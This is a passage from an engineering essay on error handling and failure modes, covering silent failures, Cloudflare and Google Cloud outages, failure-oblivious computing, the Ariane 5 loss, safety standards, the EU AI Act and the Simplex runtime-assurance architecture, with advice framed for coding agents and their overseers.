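More sophisticated checks can do much better. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns a project's existing tests into checks on the running system. For example, a ZooKeeper test creates a record, disconnects the program that owns it and verifies that the record disappears. The tool turns this test into a check that any such record in the live system disappears when its owner disconnects. Across four systems, such checks caught 15 of 20 reproduced silent failures, in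 a median of 0.188 seconds. The checks only alert operators and don't stop the system, but operators would learn almost at once of a fault that might otherwise have lasted for weeks.

Even these checks can miss a plausible wrong number. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) gives the example of a flight simulator that gets the conditions slightly wrong, an error users cannot notice without specific knowledge of the system. Bajaj separates failures that a known but missing monitor would have caught from those that no available signal could reveal. The second kind includes a bug in TRL, a library for training language models, in which a mistake in one formula corrupted training while the usual progress measures looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with another developer's published specification.

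The invoice job has the same weakness. If the bank sends 1.01 instead of 1.10, the rate passes the plausibility check, and only a comparison with a second source can expose the error. If the overseer asks for today's rate when the contracts require the rate on the delivery date, the job runs as instructed and raises no error.

### Testing, review and proof

Testing, code review and formal proof can find faults before a program goes into use, so they mainly lower *p*. Loud failure limits the damage from the faults they miss. The table shows what each method could catch in the invoice job.

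| Fault | Tests | Code review | Proof | Checks while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server is down and the code uses a rate of 1.0 | If a test disconnects the server | If the reviewer reads the handler closely | If the specification forbids it | With a second source for the rate |
| The bank sends 110 | If a test tries absurd rates | If the reviewer notices the missing check | If the specification limits the rate | With a plausibility check |
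| The bank sends 1.01 instead of 1.10 | No | Unlikely | No | With a second source for the rate |
| The overseer asked for the wrong day's rate | No | If the reviewer knows the contracts | No | No |

Tests cover a limited set of examples. In 73% of the silent failures that Lou, Jing and Huang studied, the project already tested the behaviour that later broke, but with different inputs, settings or timing. Tests can also repeat the programmer's mistake. In the incident with the unread log message, Wu's tests placed the missing file where the code expected it, not where the real system kept it.

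A code reviewer can question the specification itself, which the other methods take as given. But reviewers may not look for hidden failures. Parris argues that reviewers mostly ask whether code works, and that code which hides its failures usually works under normal conditions. He did not measure how often reviewers miss hidden failures.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a precise specification, and it can cover every possible input. If it covers only the underlying algorithm, it can still leave a gap between the algorithm and the program. Google gives the example of Paxos, a procedure by which several computers agree on the same data. Such algorithms are "infallible in theory", but programs that use them contain bugs and guesses, such as how long to wait for a computer that does not answer. A proof about the code itself would close much of this gap, but it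 would still rest on assumptions about the outside world, including that the bank reports the exchange rate honestly.

The specification also has to be in a form that a computer can use. In 87% of the cases Lou, Jing and Huang studied, the system violated a guarantee in its documentation or settings, but much of the documentation was in ordinary prose, which no program could check. The study cannot show how often the guarantees themselves are wrong, because it counted only violations.

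Proof could also support loud failure directly. An overseer might ask for a proof that the invoice job never saves a file unless the bank has supplied a rate. This property is much easier to specify than the correctness of the whole job, and proving it would rule out the hidden rate of 1.0 on every night, including nights that no test covers.

A person who knows what the results should look like may be the best detector of a wrong specification or a plausible but wrong rate. Wu set aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output as an ordinary user would, with no programming. Wu continued to find more silent failures this way than the automatic checks did.

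## When should an online service keep running after an error?

Stopping an online service can cut off all its customers at once, whereas stopping the invoice job delays the bills by a few hours. Designers of online services therefore have a stronger reason to let them keep running after an error. An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 was close to a direct comparison of the two choices, because the same bad file reached two versions of one program. The new version crashed, while the old one kept running and gave wrong results, according to the detailed account Cloudflare (2025) published that day. Neither Cloudflare nor the independent engineers who analysed the outage attributed the faulty code to an AI, but a coding agent faces the same choice whenever it writes an error handler for such a service.

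### One bad file, two programs

Requests to Cloudflare customers' websites pass through a program called the core proxy. One of its modules uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or an automated program sent it. Customers can write rules that block requests with bot-like scores. The model needs a "feature file", a list of the traits it examines. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to all its servers so the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

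That morning, engineers changed the access permissions of the database that produced the file. The query that generated the file did not specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it also returned duplicate entries from a second part. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most the module had reserved memory for.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one. In the new proxy, the file check correctly returned an error, but the code that received the error did not handle it, and the program crashed. Visitors to the affected websites got an error page. The old proxy showed no errors but wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers' blocking rules treated requests with that score as coming from bots, so websites with such rules turned away many human visitors. Customers on the old proxy who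 did not use the score were unaffected.

Cloudflare's engineers judged that the old proxy did less harm and moved two services back to it during the outage. This is useful evidence for keeping a service running after an error, but it is weaker than a controlled experiment. The customers on the two proxies may have differed in other ways, and Cloudflare has not published how many visitors each version turned away.

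The old proxy could have done even less harm. It gave the requests a score of zero, which looks like a real score, just as a rate of 1.0 looks like a real exchange rate. If it had marked them as unscored, the blocking rules could have skipped them, and customers would have lost only some protection against bots.

### Two hours to explain a crash

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions. |
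| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic. |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem. |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call. |
| 13:05 | They move two services to the old proxy. |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger. |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files. |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches all servers, and most traffic recovers. |
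| 17:06 | The last services recover. |

Cloudflare detected the crash within three minutes, but needed another two hours to find the cause. The repair then took 53 minutes.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault, and there had recently been a series of large attacks. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs on outside infrastructure. The network was failing on and off because the database change was reaching Cloudflare's machines gradually, so each new feature file was good or bad depending on which machine had produced it. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) explains that such intermittent symptoms are generally much harder to diagnose than steady ones.

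The crash was prompt and easy to detect, but it was only partly a loud failure because the error message didn't give the cause. The message, `called Result::unwrap() on an Err value`, identified the kind of statement that failed but not the file or its limit. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, estimates that logging the original error and setting an alert for sudden increases would have saved an hour or two. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* argues that the engineers could have fixed the problem from the start by copying an older file, but did not know that they needed to.

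If the message had been "Feature file rejected: more than 200 features", the engineers might have understood the cause when they opened the incident call. If they had, and the repair had still taken 53 minutes, most traffic would have recovered at about 12:30 instead of 14:30.

Error reporting also slowed the network's responses. Cloudflare's debugging tools automatically add information to every uncaught error, and there were so many errors that this used a large amount of processor time.

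A second outage on 5 December 2025 was much shorter. Cloudflare (2025) reports that an automated alert came three minutes after the faulty change, and that engineers had undone the change after 25 minutes. This time the error message included the script, the line number and the missing piece of data. The better message may have helped, but it may also have helped that the failure was steady and began within a minute of a change the engineers had made on purpose.

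In December the old proxy crashed instead, affecting customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic. Engineers had switched off some test rules that had no effect on customers. The proxy skipped the rules correctly, but then failed while looking for their results and returned an error for the whole request. Carrying on would clearly have been better, since nobody needed those results. The new proxy avoided the crash without any fallback because its programmers had written it in Rust, a language whose strict rules about data types prevent this kind of mistake.

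If every customer had still been using the old proxy in November, the fault would have done less harm per hour but could have lasted much longer and done more harm in total, like the invoice job's hidden fallback. No errors would have appeared, and Cloudflare would probably have learned of the problem from customers whose visitors could not get in. Those customers might have suspected their own blocking rules first. In the actual outage, the wrong scores ended at about 14:30 because the new proxy's crashes had led engineers to the bad file.

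The engineers' decision at 13:05 avoided this problem. They moved Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare services rely on, and Access, which controls who can reach a company's applications, to the old proxy. Both services then had fewer errors. Everyone involved already knew that something was wrong and was looking for the cause, so switching to the quieter program could not leave them unaware of the fault.

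### Old data first

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had reviewed how its critical products fail. They now fail stale where possible, keeping the last good data, and otherwise fail open or closed, case by case. In simplified Python, the bot module could follow this order as shown here:

```python
def load_features(new_file):
    try:
        features = parse(new_file)       # raises an error above 200 features
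        remember(features)
    except InvalidFile as error:
        alert(f"Feature file rejected: {error}")
        features = last_good_features()  # fail stale; None if there are none
    return features

def bot_score(request, features):
    if features is None:
        return None                      # fail open: the request has no score
    return model(request, features)
```

The first function alerts the overseer whenever it rejects a file. The second returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, if no good file exists. The blocking rules must then skip any request without a score.

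Old data is a good substitute in this case because it worked five minutes earlier. The model would have kept scoring requests and missed only the latest changes in bot behaviour. Failing open would have removed all bot protection, and failing closed would have blocked the traffic, much as the crash did.

In other cases old data is dangerous. Suppose a company removes a former employee from the list of people who may log in, and the server rejects the new list because of an unrelated mistake in it. If the server fails stale, the former employee can still log in. The risk also grows with time. Entropic Thoughts asks how long the bot module can run on an outdated file before anybody finds out, and a designer should have an answer before the first failure. The limit might be a day for the bot file and a few minutes for the login list.

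The November outage also included reasonable examples of failing closed and failing open. For about an hour and a half, Access could not check most new logins, so it failed closed and showed those users an error page. People who had already logged in could keep working. For a payroll system, this is better than letting everyone in unchecked. Cloudflare's email filter failed open when it lost one of its sources of information about senders. It kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately, with no serious effect on customers.

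Customers may also want the same bot filter to fail in different ways. An online shop might accept some bots to avoid losing sales, but a ticket seller might prefer a short outage to selling every seat to resellers' bots. Cloudflare expects to let customers choose whether some services fail open (let traffic through) or fail closed (block it).

### Gradual rollout

The bad file did so much damage partly because it spread across Cloudflare's network so quickly. Cloudflare already released new software gradually, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and could reverse a bad release automatically. It did not do this for configuration, the data that controls how the software behaves. Cloudflare said in December 2025 that a configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds. It has since built Snapstone, which releases configuration in stages, monitors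 the effects and restores the old version if something goes wrong.

If the bad feature file had first gone to 1% of the servers, and the monitoring system had taken five minutes to detect the crashes and restore the old file, the harm would have equaled that of a three-second full outage. The real outage lasted 182 minutes from the first errors to the recovery of most traffic.

Gradual rollout works only if the monitoring system can detect the failure. A system that counts error pages will catch a file that crashes the proxy, but it may approve a file that gives every request a score of zero unless it also checks for unusual scores. Gradual rollout therefore strengthens the case for crashing in the early stages, when a crash affects few customers and keeps a bad file from reaching the rest. Once a component serves all customers, failing stale (continuing to run on the last good version) is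 usually better.

Staged releases also delay urgent configuration changes. During the December outage, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Releasing such a change in stages leaves some customers exposed for longer. Cloudflare says near-instant changes are rarely necessary, but a company that filters attacks will sometimes need them.

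### Programs that ignore their own errors

In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004), Rinard, Cadar and colleagues tested a much more extreme way to keep a program running after an error. They tested it on programs written in C, which does not check whether a program stays within the memory it has reserved. If a C program reserves space for ten numbers and writes an eleventh, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The program may crash, or an attacker may exploit the mistake to take control of it.

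Some compilers, the tools that turn source code into a runnable program, can add checks that stop the program at the first such mistake. The researchers' compiler added similar checks but kept the program running. In Python, the added code would look roughly like this:

```python
def write(buffer, i, value):
    if 0 <= i < len(buffer):
        buffer[i] = value             # otherwise discard the value

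def read(buffer, i):
    if 0 <= i < len(buffer):
        return buffer[i]
    return next(invented_values)      # otherwise make up a value
```

The invented values run through the small integers, with extra zeros and ones because programs read those most often. The variety matters because one tested program sometimes searched for a slash character past the end of its reserved memory. The search would never have ended if the invented values had not included the code for a slash.

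The team tested five widely used programs with known memory errors. For each one, they compared a version that stopped at the first error with a version that ignored it.

| Program | Cause of the error | Version that stops | Version that carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, an email reader | A message with an unusual sender field | Exits on starting, so the user can't read any mail | Cuts the field short in the message list, but opens the message correctly |
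| Apache, a web server | A web address that matches a complicated rewriting rule | Loses one process and starts another | Serves the correct page |
| Sendmail, a mail-delivery program | A specially written address, and also every routine check for new mail | Exits on starting | Rejects the address as too long |
| Midnight Commander, a file manager | An archive with certain links, or a blank line in the settings | Exits | Displays the links as broken |
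| Mutt, an email reader | A folder name that becomes too long when converted | Exits on starting | Reports that the folder does not exist |

In each case the program dealt with the bad input and carried on with its other work. Restarting would not have helped the users of Pine, because the same message would still have been in the mailbox. Restarts worked for Apache, but they took time. When the researchers sent it a flood of harmful requests, the version that ignored errors served other visitors 5.7 times as fast as the version that kept replacing its processes.

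With the added checks, Pine took up to 8 times as long to handle a request and Sendmail almost 4 times as long, while Apache took only 3% to 6% longer. Even Pine's slowest operation took about 3 milliseconds, which no user would notice.

Rinard and colleagues attribute the good results to what they call short error propagation distances, meaning that an error in one request has little or no effect on the next. Discarding the bad writes also protects the rest of the program's memory. In two of the programs, the damaged data did not affect the result. Apache, for example, lost information about parts of the address that its rules could never refer to. In the others, it led to a case the programmers had already planned for, such as a missing folder.

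The main objection is that an invented value can spread. If the invoice job used an invented exchange rate, it would multiply every amount by it, and no later step would reject the results. The researchers themselves expect their method to work poorly for numerical programs, because a single error can affect much of a calculation. They add that a program may follow a path its programmer never considered and produce unacceptable results.

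Their evidence about silent failures is also limited. They used some of the programs in their daily work, and ran their project's website on the modified Apache for nine months without seeing anything unusual or receiving complaints. This would reveal crashes and obvious mistakes, but a plausible wrong result could have gone unnoticed. The tests also focused on known security holes in five programs, so they can't show how often invented values would be harmless in general.

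Developers who rely on a recovery mechanism may also try less hard to remove errors, which Rinard and colleagues call a "bystander effect". They suggest banning their method during development, and their compiler can keep a log of the errors it suppresses. In Sendmail, this log showed a steady stream of memory errors during normal use. They also list being able to safely ignore some security updates as a possible advantage for administrators, but ignoring those updates would leave the underlying errors in place.

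An agent that writes `except Exception` around a block of code copies only part of this method. The researchers' compiler blocked each bad write, so the rest of the program's data stayed intact. An exception handler usually doesn't repair data that the program changed before the exception.

### Fallbacks that make an outage worse

Amazon's objections to fallbacks come from long experience with large services. The AWS article on the subject grew out of an internal document that its author wrote in 2006. Its main example is an outage from around 2001, when Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds next to its products. The speeds were in a database that could not handle a query for every product on every page, so each web server kept copies in a cache, a store of recently used data. If its cache failed, the server would query the database directly:

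```python
if cache_healthy:
    speed = speed_from_cache(product)
else:
    speed = speed_from_database(product)
```

The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the whole website went down because its servers were waiting for it to respond. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped because they needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

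The article gives several general reasons to avoid fallbacks:

- Tests easily miss the conditions that matter. Testing a single server with a broken cache would not have revealed Amazon's problem.
- A fallback can sit unused for years with a bug in it. By the time it runs, the engineers have probably forgotten how it works.
- The second method is usually worse in some way, or it would be the first method. Amazon had built the cache precisely because the database could not handle the queries.
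- The effort would often do more good if engineers spent it on making the main method more reliable.

An outage at Cloudflare shows that a fail-open design can cause the same problem. Cloudflare (2024) describes a program that forwards web traffic records (logs) to customers who request them. On 14 November 2024, a bug gave this program an empty list of customers. An old safeguard was designed to forward every customer's logs if the list was missing, so that none would be lost. Engineers corrected the list in less than five minutes, but the safeguard had already taken effect.

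The safeguard dated from when Cloudflare had much less traffic, and nobody had regularly tested whether the rest of the system could cope with it. The next program in the chain suddenly had to manage 40 times as many separate stores of data and became unresponsive. No one had configured its protection against such overload. Over the next three and a half hours, Cloudflare lost about 55% of the logs it should have sent to customers. If logs flowed steadily, that was nearly two hours' worth, whereas stopping during the original mistake would have lost less than five minutes' worth.

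In both outages, the fallback created far more work than the normal method. The AWS article does not clearly distinguish such fallbacks from those that add little work or reduce it. Leaving out the shipping speeds would also have been a fallback, but it would have reduced the load on the database. Using an old feature file adds hardly any work and runs the same scoring code as usual. Most of the article's objections are therefore much weaker against failing stale than against switching to a second source of data.

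Some of Amazon's recommended alternatives resemble failing stale. One service sends other machines login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the machines can keep using them if the service breaks down. The article also recommends letting the calling program handle an error, or using both the main and backup methods all the time so that engineers know both work.

Amazon's case against fallbacks rests on its own engineers' experience and one detailed story. Fallbacks that work leave no outage to write about, so such stories make fallbacks look worse than they are. Other advice is more favourable. AWS's customer guidance *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation* suggests queuing new data while the main database is down, so a service can still accept requests. Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash recommend fallbacks as a last resort for problems that retries cannot solve, and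 acknowledge that the fallback is often slower or gives worse results.

Code meant to protect a service can also fail. The December outage began when engineers used a kill switch, which quickly disables a faulty rule. The switch had worked many times before, but nobody had used it on that type of rule. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches as valuable but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity and therefore new ways to fail. An overseer should therefore count each fallback that an agent adds as more code to test.

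### Restarting into the same error

A crash is often harmless if a restart fixes it, but some faults persist after a restart. Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, had an outage involving such a fault on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google Cloud customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report on the outage.

The failure occurred in Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to Google's services are authorized and within the customer's quota. Google had added a new kind of quota check two weeks earlier. It released the code region by region, but the new check ran only if a policy used it, and no policy did during the release. Then someone entered a policy with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, it crashed,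 restarted, read them again and crashed again.

This is a Bohrbug, in Gray's terms. Its trigger was in the stored data, so restarting could not help. Releasing the code gradually did not help either, because the policy that triggered the fault spread everywhere at once.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, far faster than Cloudflare's did. They had built the new check with an off switch, and they finished turning the check off everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage began. Smaller regions soon recovered. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed to read. In us-central1, engineers had to limit how quickly new copies started, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

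The usual way to prevent this is randomized exponential backoff, which Service Control did not have. After its *n*-th failed attempt, each copy waits for a random time before trying again:

wait = random time between 0 and min(*m*, *b* · 2ⁿ)

Here *b* is a short starting interval and *m* is the longest interval allowed. Suppose 6,000 copies restart together, and each has to read once from a database that can handle 500 reads per second. If all the copies try at once, they send twelve times as many requests as the database can handle in a second. Many will fail and try again, which keeps the database overloaded. If the copies spread the reads randomly over a minute, the database receives about 100 requests per second and can answer them all. If attempts still fail, the longer intervals reduce the load further. Candea and Fox varied the waiting times in their crash-only design for the same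 reason.

People can overload a recovering service as well. Ten minutes after Cloudflare had restored most of its traffic in November, a backlog of customers trying to log in slowed its control panel. Repeated login attempts made this worse, and the problem lasted 50 minutes. A service designed to stop after an error therefore has to have a plan for restarting, and any estimate of the harm from stopping should account for the time the restart takes.

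Google's engineers noticed its outage immediately, but many customers had trouble finding out about it. Google's status page depended on the service that had failed, so Google took about an hour to post the first public notice. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Cloudflare's November outage likewise took down Downdetector, a website people use to check whether other services are working. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Downdetector and the real cost of no upstream dependencies* reports that Downdetector relied on Cloudflare.

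Google now plans to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests if one of the checks fails. This makes sense for quotas, because Google loses only a little money or capacity if some customers use more than their share for 40 minutes. It would be a bad rule for permissions, because strangers could read customers' data. Separating the checks would let Google choose a different behaviour for each.

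### When each choice wins

| Choice | It works best when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail stale | A recent good copy exists, and using it for a while does little harm | Cloudflare's feature file |
| Fail open | The service is still useful without the failed part, and leaving it out does not increase the load | Google's quota check |
| Fail closed | Letting a request through could do lasting harm | Logins through Access |
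| Crash and restart | The cause is likely to be transient, and restarts are quick and spread out | A passing fault in one of eBid's components |
| Stop until a person acts | Wrong results would spread into later work, and a delay is affordable | The invoice job without a usable rate |

All five choices need an alert that gives the cause. The alert matters most for the first two, because customers may notice too little to report the problem. Any substitute value must also be distinguishable from a real one, which Cloudflare's zero was not.

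The harm from continuing after an error depends largely on how far the error can spread. A web server can often finish one damaged request and begin the next with clean data. If the server writes the damaged result to a database, other programs may use it for weeks, so the case for stopping is much stronger. One service can therefore need different responses to different errors. An online shop could leave out its shipping speeds and use yesterday's product recommendations, but still refuse to take a payment if it can't confirm the price.

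A coding agent often cannot tell from the code which case applies. The code for checking a quota may look much like the code for checking a permission, and a feature file does not show how quickly it becomes outdated. The overseer has to supply these facts, including the maximum acceptable age of data and how much load the rest of the system can take.

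## What if the system must not stop?

People can die when the software in a machine stops, whereas a stopped website makes its customers wait. The danger depends largely on whether the machine has a safe state within reach, meaning a condition in which it can do no harm. A train can reach one by braking to a standstill, but an aircraft in flight has none until it lands.

A fail-safe design moves the machine into its safe state when something goes wrong. Many trains, for example, use air pressure to hold their brakes off, so a burst pipe applies the brakes. A fail-operational design keeps performing a vital function after a fault, because the machine can't reach a safe state soon enough.

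Most machines need some of both, since reaching a safe state takes time. A vehicle moving at speed *v* with a braking deceleration of *a* needs this distance to stop:

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 800 metres and 40 seconds to stop. Its brakes must keep working for those 40 seconds, whatever happens to the rest of its software.

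| Machine | Safe state | What has to keep working until then |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Standstill | Brakes, for under a minute |
| Radiation-therapy machine | Beam off | The switch that cuts the beam |
| Driverless car on a motorway | Parked off the road | Steering, brakes and sensors, for perhaps a minute |
| Airliner | Parked after landing | Flight controls, possibly for hours |
| Pacemaker in a patient who depends on it | None | Pacing, indefinitely |

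A safe state helps only if the machine detects the fault. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, could have switched off its beam at any time.

### Ariane 5

The best-documented case against stopping on every error is the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The uncrewed rocket broke up about 30 seconds after lift-off. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one number in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket had two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software.

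1. Both units were still running a routine that aligns their instruments before launch. After lift-off its results have no meaning.
2. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion raised an exception that no code handled.
3. The specification prescribed the same response to any exception. The unit had to report the failure, save the circumstances to permanent memory and shut down its processor. The standby unit did this first.
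4. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later, and the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, air pressure tore it apart, and it destroyed itself as designed.

The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail, but protected only four, to keep the processor's load below 80%. They believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three small. The horizontal value did stay small on the older Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast.

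The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because this had let Ariane 4 resume an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 4 had used the feature once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 did not need it.

This case is awkward for anyone who tells a coding agent never to swallow an exception. If the conversion had silently returned 32,767, the alignment routine would have produced a useless result that nobody needed, and the flight would probably have continued. Instead, the unit did much of what a fail-loud system is supposed to do. It detected the error at once and recorded the cause, which investigators later recovered from the wreckage. The board concluded that it was "the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal".

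Restarting the inertial unit could not have helped either. The unit works out its orientation by adding up movements from a known starting point, and the board considered its orientation too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown. Crash-only programs and supervisor trees depend on restarting quickly from safely stored data, and the unit had no such data.

The units also reported the failure badly. The main computer could not distinguish their diagnostic data from real measurements, just as Cloudflare's customers could not distinguish a missing bot score from a score of zero. Recognising the data would probably not have saved the rocket, since the board thought its loss was inevitable once both units had stopped, but it would have kept the computer from commanding a violent turn.

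### What the board recommended

The board made 14 recommendations, several of which would change how errors are handled. The board said that no sensor should stop sending its "best effort" data, and that engineers should consider confining an exception to the task in which it occurs and providing a backup for that task. It also said that no function should run in flight unless the flight needs it, and that a failing component should send more data to the ground so that investigators depend less on finding the wreckage.

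In simplified Python, confining the exception could have looked like this:

```python
try:
    bias = to_16_bit(horizontal_bias)    # fails above 32,767
except OverflowError as error:
    report(error)
    stop_task("alignment")               # navigation carries on
```

This version is as loud as the original but stops only the part that failed. It is also safer than returning 32,767, which is safe only if nobody needs the number.

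Best-effort data, like any other substitute value, needs to be marked so that it isn't mistaken for a normal measurement. Otherwise data from a broken sensor can steer the rocket as badly as the diagnostic data did.

The board also criticised the testing. Nobody had tested the units against Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. In 1992 the project had decided to use simulated units in its full flight simulations. When investigators ran the real software with data from the flight, it failed the same way it had in the air.

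### Why the second unit did not help

The rule about shutting down makes sense for a hardware fault, because a broken gyroscope should go silent so that a healthy one can take over. According to the board, the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only such random failures and assumed that software was correct until shown to be at fault. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct.

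Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hardware failure during a flight, and the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is then 1 in a million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the flight produces a value their software cannot handle. Both units receive that value, so the chance of losing both is about 1 in 1,000, and adding a third or fourth copy would not reduce it.

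Gray's pairs of processes at Tandem also ran identical code, but they usually survived because most of the faults he counted were transient. Ariane's fault was a deterministic bug, or Bohrbug, and running two copies of an agent's program doesn't protect against this kind of bug.

One lost rocket cannot show how often it is better to carry on than to stop, and flights on which a faulty unit shut down and its spare took over do not lead to public inquiries. But the board established the causes of this failure beyond reasonable doubt, and they apply to any system with a blanket rule to stop, because under such a rule an error in an unnecessary task triggers the same response as an error in a vital one.

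### Deadlines and evidence

Safety standards do not require a program to always stop or always continue. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats IEC 61508 as the general benchmark of good practice. HSE describes a typical safety system as sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, plus parts such as valves that bring the plant to a safe state.

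The standard measures such a system by its "safety integrity", the probability that it performs its safety functions when needed. The IEC, which publishes the standard, explains that safety integrity covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures such as software errors (IEC, 2022). An analysis of Ariane's two units that counted only hardware failures would therefore have been incomplete.

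IEC 61508 also sets a deadline, which Brown (2000), also of HSE, discusses under the name "process safety time". It is roughly the time between a dangerous failure and the harm it can cause. Where a plant relies on a diagnostic check to prevent the harm, the following must hold:

time between checks + time to reach a safe state < process safety time

If a reactor becomes dangerous 10 seconds after its control program fails, and the relief valve takes 4 seconds to open, the check has to run at least every 6 seconds.

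ISO 26262 calls the corresponding limit for cars the fault-tolerant time interval. If a car cannot reach its safe state within the interval, the standard allows for an "emergency operation" that keeps it safe in the meantime, for example by maintaining steering until the car has pulled off the road.

These deadlines affect where a failure must be reported first. If harm follows within half a second, no person can act in time, so the report must go first to another part of the machine and then to the overseer.

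DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, focuses on evidence that the software meets its requirements. Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines as one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so a manufacturer cannot demonstrate such a rate by test flights alone.

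DO-178C instead asks developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a line that permits reverse thrust:

```python
if on_ground and speed < limit:
    allow_reverse_thrust()
```

Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Even this demanding rule can miss errors. Ariane's conversion line would have passed a test with an ordinary velocity, and the rule would have counted the line as tested.

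### What the EU's AI Act adds

The robustness rules in the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, require high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves its intended limits.

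The article lets the developer decide whether the system stops or continues. It also does not require a backup to differ from the main system, so two identical units like Ariane's could count as redundancy, although they might still not meet the general duty to be resilient.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply as follows:

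| High-risk AI system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, cars, trains and, since the amendment, machinery (Section B) | Not directly; separate rules for each sector have to reflect it |

The Commission has to write equivalent requirements for machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Most systems put on the market before the relevant date need to comply only if their design changes significantly.

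The Act covers AI systems, and a braking program that an agent wrote in C would probably not count as one, since it contains no AI model when it runs. The ordinary safety standards would still apply, as they would if a person had written the program.

### A simple program that watches a complex one

An agent-written program might be too complex to verify, yet run a machine that cannot simply halt. Engineers developed the Simplex architecture for complex controllers in general, and it fits this situation. It has three parts. An advanced controller does the normal work and may contain bugs. A baseline controller can do only something simple and safe. A decision module passes on the advanced controller's commands as long as they are safe, and otherwise switches to the baseline controller.

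*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that in the traditional version of Simplex, engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, but the advanced controller doesn't need certification. *S3A* (2012) reports that engineers had used Simplex in pacemakers, advanced avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars. Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, the broader name for designs that check and override commands while a machine is running.

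For the train, a decision module could be this short:

```python
def decide(distance, speed, command):
    next_distance, next_speed = predict(distance, speed, command)
    if next_distance > next_speed**2 / (2 * BRAKING):
        return command                   # the train could still stop
    report("Backup braking", distance, speed, command)
    return FULL_BRAKE
```

Suppose the module runs once a second, and a bug makes the advanced controller hold the train at 40 metres per second towards an obstacle. The train needs 800 metres to stop. When the obstacle is 850 metres away, obeying the command for another second would leave 810 metres, so the module lets the command through. A second later, obeying again would leave only 770 metres, so the module brakes with 810 metres to go, and the train can stop 10 metres short of the obstacle.

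It has to check the train's predicted position, because braking would come too late if it waited until the train was already closer than 800 metres. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction between states that break no rule yet and states from which the machine can still avoid breaking one. For example, a car heading towards a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is not safe because it cannot stop in time.

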